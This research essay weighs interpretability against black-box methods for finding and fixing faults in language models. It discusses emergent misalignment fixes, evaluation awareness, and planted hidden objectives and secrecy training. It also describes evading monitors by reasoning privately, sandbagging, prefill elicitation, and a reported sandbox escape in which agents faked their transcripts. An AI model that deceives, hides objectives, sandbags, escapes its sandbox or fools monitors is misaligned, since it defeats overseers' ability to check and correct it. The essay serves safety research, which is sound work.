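CAFT depends on understanding more than the persona vector does. Anyone who can write an evil instruction can compute a persona vector, but CAFT requires somebody to work out which directions the training uses and decide which are unwanted. CAFT would pass the counterfactual test if that person picked out a concept nobody would have thought of from the behaviour. Emergent misalignment is a weak example because the concept to remove is the one the misbehaving model displays. Kaczér and colleagues did not include CAFT in their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would beat the scored examples.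 *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies a related idea to SAE features, using an SAE that stays fixed throughout fine-tuning.

### An instruction that does the same job

Inoculation prompting gets a similar effect by adding an instruction to the training examples. In a toy case from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then trained again with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often in capitals.

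For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They tested it on three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat the grader, and harmless but odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three had made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. When they included the instruction during training and removed it afterwards, nearly all of the misalignment disappeared, but the model still learned each dataset's narrow habit.

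A specific instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention the error had no effect. The researchers suggest that an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Preventive steering with a persona vector relies on the same reasoning but uses an activation instead of an instruction. Using an instruction requires no access to the model's internals, no extra data and no change to the training algorithm.

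It removed only a third to a half of the misalignment in the table above, although Kaczér and colleagues found it more effective in a model with 32 billion parameters. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence, but reports that restoring the instruction, or using a paraphrase of it, brings back the broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues had found a milder version of this, in which telling a treated model that it writes insecure code could trigger malicious answers.

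Mixing in harmless data has a similar problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines both this method and inoculation, and warns that common fixes can leave misalignment that appears only when the conversation contains particular cues. The low rates in the table may therefore understate misalignment for both the black-box and the white-box methods.

Developers seem to consider inoculation's weaknesses acceptable. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 2025 study in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% during reinforcement learning, and which recommended it for production. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) says that frontier models are already trained with it. That paper also found that adding examples of a model's reports about itself to the training data worked better than inoculation for GPT-4.1 on the odd-tastes dataset, though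 this required up to 50% more training examples.

### Would anyone have found these fixes without the explanation?

Inoculation prompting almost certainly didn't come from the persona features. Betley and colleagues had already found that training on insecure code lost its effect when the request gave an innocent reason for it, and Tan and colleagues explain that result as inoculation. Another 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, adds a black-box way of choosing the wording. The more strongly an instruction brings out a trait in the original model, the better it tends to suppress that trait after training, up to a point. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions by looking at outputs alone.

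Researchers could have formed the persona hypothesis without an SAE too, by reading the models' chains of thought. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some of the models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This evidence is available only when a model writes out its reasoning and mentions the character.

Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions. Saving researchers' time is a real benefit, though it is harder to measure than an improvement in a model. At about the same time, Soligo and colleagues found a general misalignment direction without an SAE, by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on good answers from those on bad ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misbehave, and removing it improved several misaligned models.

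Nobody can repeat the past work without the explanation, so these judgements rest on what each fix needed. A cleaner test would give two teams the same fault and budget but show the explanation to only one. The automated researchers working on sycophancy scored lower when they had to do without certain techniques, but they lost tools as well as knowledge.

An inoculation prompt works only if somebody can describe the unwanted trait, so the explanation would matter more if developers did not know what to describe. Nothing in a list of odd musical tastes suggests the words "malicious, evil assistant". Tan and colleagues knew to write them because they had seen how the trained model behaved. If a dataset taught something that the usual tests missed, developers would have no behaviour to describe, but they might get a description from the name of a feature that had become more active.

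Wang and colleagues offer some support for this. When they repeated their ranking using only the training examples, without the 44 prompts that bring out misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. Someone reading those 100 labels might have predicted the misbehaviour, but might also have been distracted by the other 96. Steering the features to see which ones matter still requires some test of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also note that theirs was an easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and they had already identified the fault.

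### Goodfire's attempt to make guidance routine

Goodfire wants to make this a standard part of training. The company sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in its claims about what the field can do. Its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses GPT-4o's flattery as an example. OpenAI's testers had said before release that the model felt "off", and the essay suggests that good debugging tools could have turned their impression into a specific diagnosis. OpenAI fixed the fault after release without such tools, so the claimed benefit is that the fault would never have reached users.

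Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes that researchers work out which features each training example is about to strengthen in a model, and then let the model learn only some of them. The essay imagines a model learning arithmetic from text written in the voice of a pirate. The model would otherwise learn the pirate talk too, so a developer would let it learn only the arithmetic.

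Goodfire admits there are other ways to do this, such as collecting the same solutions without the pirate talk. Its own method would have the advantage of needing no additional data and letting the developer decide example by example. Goodfire also warns that deleting the pirate part from each update eventually fails, because the model learns to express it another way. It says other algorithms avoid this, and names CAFT and preventive steering as inspirations.

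The company's best-measured result so far concerns invented facts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to correct its own mistakes. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be invented. When the estimate is high, the model keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. Two more probes, applied to a frozen copy of the original model, score the retraction or correction, and the scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. All the probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search.

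The complete system made 58% fewer invented claims than the original model. That figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less on its own | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Corrections repair the claims themselves | 13 |

The trained model keeps only the 10 points when used without the probes. The 58% also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections and choosing the best. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, so a good part of the benefit comes from monitoring the model as it writes.

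Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, against $344,000 for having Gemini check everything with web searches. The probes also beat a cheap black-box method, in which Gemma chose among 256 of its own corrections by grading them in writing. That method succeeded nearly 15 percentage points less often, so Gemma's activations held information about quality that its written grades did not capture.

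Training against an internal signal can make that signal less reliable. Goodfire acknowledges this risk but says it has not seen the problem in its own measurements so far. The company ran the tests itself and judged the results with the same Gemini procedure that had produced the labels, although the team also checked examples by hand.

This is a good result for white-box training but offers little evidence about whether explanation helps. The probes estimate how likely a claim is to be false, and nobody had to know how Gemma comes to invent facts. By Marks's definition, they would count among the simple methods that interpretability has to beat.

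A later Goodfire paper comes closer to guidance. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Training on such data teaches a model whatever distinguishes the better answers, whether or not anyone intended it. If $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ a constant that limits how far the model may move, the ideal result of training is

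$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The reward is one number, but it can be treated as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as honesty, politeness or flattery. Bhalla and colleagues use SAE features to find the concepts on which the preferred and rejected answers differ reliably, and show the developer a list of them before training starts. If the list includes flattery, the developer can remove the examples that show it, inoculate with a prompt, steer towards flattery during training, or subtract a flattery score $s$ from the reward, so that $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract.

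This framework explains why inoculation and preventive steering behave similarly. Both make the unwanted concept more likely before training starts, so the model has less reward to gain by learning it.

To test the remedies, the researchers planted five traits, including cheerfulness and overconfidence, in 5% of the prompts used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the remedies substantially reduced each trait. Removing individual words from the training data was less reliable when a trait was spread throughout an answer. The researchers knew what they had planted, so the experiment tests whether the remedies work, but not whether the list would have revealed the problem.

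The list itself did better than that on real data. The pipeline predicted that Dolci, a widely used open collection of preference data, would weaken safeguards, and models trained on Dolci were easier to jailbreak than they were before this stage. Guidance is supposed to give this kind of warning, and here it came from the data, without waiting for a finished model to fail. With that warning, developers can filter or inoculate without working with the model's internals, so any advantage from understanding has to lie in the warning. The obvious alternative is to have a language model read a few hundred of the pairs and describe how they differ. SAE features pass the counterfactual test here if they reveal differences that the language model would miss.

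## Whether looking inside a model finds failures that outside tests miss

Developers can train away only the faults they know about, as Marks's rule about visible problems implies. If tests miss a fault, a tool that reveals it may be more useful than a better way to repair it.

Some faults escape tests because they are rare. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for that model, describes a model that puts a security hole into its code about once in every million requests. Testers make far fewer requests than customers do, so they would probably never see it. To find out whether its models could do something like this, Anthropic told each one how many times it would run and that testers would check a tenth of the runs. The model had to output a particular word at least once without getting caught. None succeeded when the simulated deployment exceeded 1,000 runs, a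 tiny number compared with real use.

Outside tests miss other faults because the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, or because it has learned never to mention something that affects its behaviour. Most comparisons between black-box and white-box detection concern faults like these.

### What a method adds to existing tests

Studies usually report how often each method succeeds. A developer who already runs black-box tests has more use for a different figure, the share of the failures those tests miss that a white-box method catches:

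$$a = \frac{\text{failures missed by black-box methods and caught by white-box methods}}{\text{failures missed by black-box methods}}$$

Suppose a model has 100 faults and black-box tests find 80 of them. One white-box tool finds 70 faults, but the tests had already found all 70, so its added detection $a$ is 0. Another tool finds only 30, including 12 of the 20 that the tests missed, so its added detection is 60%. Only the second tool is worth using alongside the tests, even though it finds less than half as many faults as the first.

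Outside an experiment, nobody can count the faults that every black-box test has missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and hide it from whoever searches for it. This lets them count the misses, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

False alarms matter too, particularly when failures are rare. Suppose a company runs a detector over 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which are bad. The detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

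$$\frac{9}{9 + 99.9} \approx 8\%.$$

On a benchmark where half the transcripts are bad, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Reading 109 flagged transcripts to find nine bad ones is still much less work than reading all 10,000. But if a company automatically blocked every flagged answer, most of the blocked answers would be harmless.

A second detector with the same error rates could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Flagging only the transcripts that both detectors catch would leave about eight bad ones and one good one, so nearly 90% of the remaining alarms would be real. The second detector would add nothing if both mistook the same crime fiction for wrongdoing. This is why interpretability appeals as a "de-correlated signal" even to people who doubt that it will ever be very reliable.

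### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong for its own ends. In one, the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students and gets a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, the new model wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

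This is evaluation awareness, and it makes a perfect score hard to interpret. Models that say they are being tested rarely do anything harmful, so the score might mean that the model behaves well in general or only when it thinks it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. A developer could discard every answer that mentions a test and score the rest, but this works only if the model always says when it recognises a test.

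Anthropic's interpretability researchers therefore looked for signs of awareness in the activations. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version of the model and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On several sets of test scenarios, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the features couldn't have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested.

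They also tried a method that needs only the two models' output scores for each possible next word. If $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are those scores, text sampled from

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

exaggerates whatever distinguishes the new model from the old one, with $\alpha$ setting how much. The exaggerated model mentioned being tested more often, and often earlier in its answer. This is a check on the SAE result, and it suggests that researchers could have noticed the trend without an SAE.

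Measuring how much the awareness mattered did require changing activations. The team collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests:

| Test | Answers that mention a test, unsteered, % | Misaligned, unsteered, % | Misaligned, most harmful steering, % |
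|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80 | 0 | 8 to 9 |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100 | 0 | a few |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind used this as the motivating example in its December 2025 post, saying that Anthropic's ability to evaluate a frontier model had broken and interpretability researchers fixed it. That reading is generous, because the 8 to 9% figure comes from the most effective of the 14 directions. Most of the others gave 1 to 5% or nothing, and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without making the model incoherent. The result shows that part of the perfect score depended on something along those directions, but not how often the model would misbehave in real use.

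The steering might also have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. To check this, Anthropic steered the model along ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so steering this strongly doesn't always make the model misbehave. But a direction could still combine awareness of testing with something that keeps the model honest, and this check can't rule that out. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the prompt pairs never refer to good or bad behaviour. The concern is stronger for the SAE features, because the one for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to write words like "fraud", and a model less alert to fraud might well behave worse for that reason alone.

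In the leak scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Misbehaving models normally reason aloud about such a step, so Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model act without thinking about ethics, or degraded its reasoning. Without steering, the model had refused to delete anything and had not mentioned a test, so a developer who discarded only answers that mentioned a test would have counted this refusal as valid evidence. Steering against evaluation awareness reversed the refusal, which suggests that unstated awareness of being tested contributed to it.

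If so, the tests failed in a way that nobody could have found by reading answers, but this is only one transcript. In a broader check, Anthropic took ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the awareness features was only slightly better than chance at predicting which answers were misaligned.

Nobody concluded from this that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was secretly malicious. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that even with its awareness suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The misbehaviour rates of 9% and 11% on 100 honeypot prompts are too close to tell apart, but the gap on research sabotage is wide, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* adds that the model also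 improved on tests it could not have distinguished from real use. When the steered model did misbehave, it mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own aims. Anthropic offers a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles.

The transcripts had already shown that the tests were compromised. Examining the internals gave a rough idea of how much that mattered, and some evidence of awareness the model didn't express. Claude Haiku 4.5 also recognised its tests, and Anthropic chose not to report full results for some of them, according to a passage of that model's system card quoted by Willison. The company already distrusted the tests because of the outputs, and it expected the model to be aware even where it said nothing. Anthropic also calls for more realistic tests, which would address the same problem without steering.

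Nobody knows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it is certain that no one is testing it, so the steered results can't be checked against that behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that avoids this problem by training models to act differently under evaluation. Researchers know in advance what such a model does when it believes the situation is real, so they can check whether steering brings that behaviour out.

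### A hidden objective planted on purpose

Anthropic had already planted a fault in a model in 2025, for a blind auditing game in which investigators had to find the model's motive as well as its odd behaviour (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The motive was to score well with reward models, networks that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents until it believed in these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes it had only read about. Because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, the researchers were confident that the model was doing whatever it thought would score well. They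 also trained it never to admit this.

Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model. Each learned about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's training data.

The fastest success took a single researcher 90 minutes with an SAE. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence describing an AI that might have concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. The organisers later gave the same sentence to an ordinary search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning. It found the documents equally well, because both the sentence and the documents discussed AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The organisers had initially thought that the researcher's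 method had extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

The organisers replied with a different case. Suppose an auditor wants to know why an omelette recipe contains chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text turns up other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward models' mistakes, and turning these features on and off showed that they cause the model to add the chocolate. This is the game's best evidence that an SAE can find something that search misses, and it includes a cause as well as a suspicious document.

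The teams also got the model to reveal its hidden motive using black-box methods, so the game doesn't show that an SAE finds what every such method misses. They wrote the start of a private planning note and let the model continue it. They also had the model write both sides of a conversation. It had learned to keep its secret when it answered as the assistant, but not when it played the user, and at one point the user it wrote asked directly about the hidden motive. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* acknowledges that some behavioural techniques also work well in this game, and doesn't claim that the SAE was the best way to win.

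Every winning team depended on finding a small set of documents that explained everything, and Anthropic warns that a real fault may leave no such set. Google DeepMind also stresses in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that success relied heavily on the training data. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that a bad objective might instead emerge from reinforcement learning, without any text describing it. The researchers agreed that the explicit documents were plausibly important to all of their techniques. Four teams are too few to say much about which methods are better based on who won.

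### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Researchers have to play such a game many times to compare methods properly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this practical by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Some, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others appear only in particular conversations, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy. Half the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess. In one version of this training, they showed it answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, given to questions that had previously drawn a confession. In a tougher version, they also showed it the confessions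 as answers to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two versions of the confession training gives 56 models.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it got one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The team ran it 16 times for each model and tool. The black-box tools included starting the model's answer for it, making it write the user's next message, and having it continue raw text outside any conversation. In some conditions the investigator had to think up the inputs for these tools, and in others a helper model wrote dozens at a time. The table shows how often the investigator identified the behaviour:

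| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Three black-box tools, inputs written by the investigator | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Answers started for the model, inputs from a helper | 51.6 |
| User's messages written by the model, inputs from a helper | 53.2 |
| Raw text continued by the model, inputs from a helper | 58.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

None of the five white-box tools matched the three black-box tools with a helper, and steering towards honesty was the worst of the five. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training. On models given the tougher secrecy training, the investigator's success was three to four percentage points lower with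 white-box tools than with chat alone.

Some models in the benchmark are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when somebody brings up specific legislation. For the easiest of these models, ordinary chat revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the investigator saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 runs. Continuing raw text with a helper found it in 15, leaving only one miss that the SAE could have caught. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, found it in 14.

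Outside tests can also find failures that white-box tools miss. One such failure is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped find it, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

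A benchmark like this can show whether a tool that is weaker on average makes different mistakes from a stronger one. One example, although it is a black-box tool, is Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. With Petri's summaries, the investigator succeeded 30.9% of the time, less often than with chat alone. It found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat, but found a bias towards animal welfare in only 37, against 60 with chat. If the runs were independent, two chat-only audits would find the deference about 46% of the time. One audit of each kind would find it about 74% of the time, and would still find the animal-welfare bias 97% of the time. These estimates are rough because the 64 runs are spread over four differently trained models, but they show why it can be a mistake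 to reject a method for its lower average.

The white-box tools in *AuditBench* might be more useful than the investigator's results with them suggest. One model cheats at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as investigators become more capable. The black-box tools had the same problem until a helper model supplied the inputs. Sceptics can fairly reply that tools are supposed to help current investigators.

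Steering towards honesty, a white-box method, failed in a more worrying way. It often made models admit to misalignment that they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. Marks had already warned about false confessions, because someone who extracts a secret may have no independent way to check it.

An error in the benchmark's training data also accidentally taught some of the models to carry on past the end of their answers and write the user's reply themselves. The team discovered this by having a language model read 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for anything odd. The fault appeared in about a fifth of them, almost all from models that had been through the tougher secrecy training. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. So they found the only fault that nobody had planted by reading outputs, though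 it was not a subtle one.

Planted faults probably give white-box tools an advantage, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave conspicuous traces in its activations that natural faults may not leave. If so, the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones even though the test design somewhat favored them.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

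Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried to remove that advantage. They trained three kinds of model to use information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction. The third answers personal questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but never says which. Two of the models needed only a few hundred training examples, so the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to keep the secret from standing out in the activations.

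A smaller language model served as the auditor, guessing the secret from each technique's results. The white-box techniques rest on the argument that a model must represent information somewhere inside it to act on it. Besides SAEs, the team used the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. While the third model was generating a denial that it had any information about the user's gender, these methods could find strong signals for "female" in its activations. The researchers chose the published examples for clarity, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

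The white-box techniques consistently helped the auditor, but prefilling, a black-box technique, worked best on all three kinds of model. In prefilling, the auditor asks the model for its secret, writes the opening of its reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. The model tends to produce the most likely continuation, which is often the secret. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked very well, probably because its training in secrecy applied mainly to the assistant's side.

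These secrets were planted for the experiment, but *Spilling the Beans* (2025) cites another experiment in which prefilling got DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to discuss political subjects that its developer had trained it to avoid. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) extends this work. One of its prefills rewords a question about the treatment of Falun Gong detainees as the start of a sentence for the model to finish, without adding any information.

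Prefilling is a black-box method because it needs no activations, but not every outsider can use it. When *Spilling the Beans* appeared, Anthropic's developer interface accepted prefilled replies and OpenAI's did not. Having the model write the user's messages or continue raw text also requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives. An outside auditor may therefore need a company's permission to run the strongest black-box tests, although that should be easier to get than a copy of the model's activations. *Spilling the Beans* also explores training models to report their own hidden objectives when asked. This would help only if the training carried over to objectives that nobody had planted.

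### If the written reasoning stops being readable

Reading a model's chain of thought is the simplest black-box method, and sometimes it is enough. Google DeepMind sees explaining why a model took a harmful action as one of the main uses of interpretability. Yet when its own team investigated why Gemini seemed to resist being shut down in a test, they didn't need to examine the model's internals. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and the resistance went away when the team clarified this in the prompt. With mechanistic methods, the team might have reached the same conclusion after much more work, or might have gone looking for a drive towards self-preservation that wasn't there.

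This method is only as good as the reasoning a model writes down. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task at the same time without arousing the suspicion of an older Claude model acting as a monitor. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and Anthropic attributes even those successes to the monitor's mistakes. When it could reason privately, it succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for the previous best model. In a similar test, it had to do poor work on purpose without making it look deliberate. It could lower its performance by more than a third without attracting much more suspicion when it could reason privately, but otherwise it was no better at this than earlier models.

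A model that stopped writing out its reasoning, or wrote it in a form people couldn't follow, would seriously weaken this baseline. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* illustrates the second possibility with a chatbot that praises a user's joke. Its reasoning is written in a simple letter-substitution code and, when decoded, says that the pun is stale but the user might want validation. The answer alone gives no reason for concern. Marks suggests that researchers work on decoding such reasoning, and that they should probably also try ordinary machine translation methods that don't need paired examples of coded and plain text. Even here, these black-box methods might work better than looking inside the model.

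He also hopes for ways of extracting secrets that work as well on stronger models as on weaker ones, since more capable models will probably get better at resisting trick questions. *AuditBench* tests this only crudely, using tougher secrecy training as a stand-in for greater ability. On models trained on conversations and then given the tougher training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. The deferred-payoff argument predicts that black-box baselines will lose their advantage on such models and white-box tools will start to win. The baselines did lose most of their advantage, but the white-box tools did not start to win.

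Looking inside a model sometimes reveals a cause that someone reading its transcripts would be unlikely to guess. *Section 4b*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a white-box investigation of cases where the model took reckless, destructive actions while working on its own. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a cautious and analytical character, had the opposite effect. In runs without steering, activations for positive emotions were also higher, and those for caution lower, just before a destructive action.

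A reader trying to predict reckless behaviour from a transcript would probably look for signs of frustration. If the notes are accurate, that would be a mistake, and examining the model's internals corrected it. But deliberation is partly visible from outside. A monitor that flagged destructive commands issued after unusually little reasoning might catch many of the same cases, and comparing the two methods on the same transcripts would show how many more the emotion signals catch. Such a monitor would be easy to build while models still write down their deliberation.

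## Whether the research should be done now or later

Developers can still check for reckless behaviour by reading what a model writes before it acts. Defenders of interpretability want a replacement ready before that stops working. Their fourth premise is that researchers couldn't prepare one equally well by waiting. This premise could be false even if the other three are true. The understanding might come too late to be useful, or be easier to gain once the dangerous models exist. AI systems might also take over the research and do it much faster than people can.

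### When an early start changes the outcome

A simple calculation shows how these possibilities interact. Suppose that understanding some dangerous behaviour would take researchers $W$ years at today's pace, that developers need the result in $D$ years, and that from year $A$ onwards AI systems multiply the pace of research by $s$. By the deadline, researchers who start now will have done $A + s(D-A)$ years' worth of work. Those who wait for the AI help will have done $s(D-A)$. Starting now makes the difference between success and failure only if

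$$s(D-A) < W \le A + s(D-A).$$

With illustrative values of $A = 2$, $D = 5$ and $s = 3$, the early group does 11 years' worth of work and the late group does 9. The early start therefore matters only if the job takes between 9 and 11 years of work, since both groups would finish a shorter job and neither would finish a longer one. Nobody knows how much work it takes to understand a model well enough to catch it lying, so it would take some luck for the job to fall in so narrow a range.

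This calculation undervalues early work because it includes only the hours. If the first two years also produced datasets, tests and tools that raised the later multiplier from 3 to 4, the early group would do 14 years' worth of work, and its head start would matter for any job that needs between 9 and 14 years of work. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* expects AI to automate much of the ambitious programme, but also thinks that work done now could prepare for that automation.

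Good tests may be the most useful preparation. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could repair models because they had benchmarks to score themselves against, while an agent told to "understand" a model has nothing comparable. Gao thinks that if researchers designed very good measures of interpretability and improved their methods against them, they could produce an interpretable GPT-1 and learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. OpenAI released those models in 2018 and 2019, so even under this plan the ambitious programme has a long way to go before it reaches current systems, and it probably needs AI help more than any other approach does.

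The same help would also speed up black-box methods and AI development itself. If $D$ shrinks as $s$ grows, researchers can't count on automation to make up for a late start.

### Waiting for the problem to appear

Some problems are hard to study early because nobody knows what form they will take. Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. But the team finds this hard to work on productively because it is too unsure what such models will look like.

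Evaluation awareness is a case where waiting worked fairly well. People had theorised about it for years, but according to the DeepMind team, hardly anyone observed it before 2025. When it spoiled the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers got an informative result with a steering vector made from contrasting prompts, and the DeepMind team can't think of a method it would expect to do better. The researchers didn't need a theory of evaluation awareness in advance, but they did need steering, which others had developed while working on unrelated behaviours. That early work on a general method helped, whereas early work on evaluation awareness itself would have had no suitable model to study.

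Investigators had no such method in July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. The agents had expected a scorer to read these transcripts and had researched how to fake or delete them. METR found successful small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better attempts that it had missed. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

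Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's contains the words "activation" or "interpretability", and Henry concludes from this that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read its internals. He adds that this wasn't only a choice, since the tools for reading such an episode are young. That supports starting early, because someone has to build the tool, try it on long agentic tasks and keep the model available before an emergency happens.

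But he also quotes OpenAI's finding that its ordinary monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. By that account, the company failed to switch on a simple method it already had, and more interpretability research would not have helped.

### Research whose use nobody can foresee

Richard Ngo, who had defended curiosity in his reply to Charbel-Raphaël's essay, made a stronger objection under DeepMind's post. He argued that asking whether work has a route to impact, or will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, because curiosity and a wish for deep truths often drive those discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within a decade. He called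 this a provocative version of his claim and said his complaint was mostly about other parts of AI safety that he thinks have stopped trying to solve the problem.

Other commenters disagreed with him. One replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that some people sincerely believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries everyone. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that deep learning researchers had set this aside to pursue results that were easier to measure. He admitted that such a theory is easy to support in hindsight.

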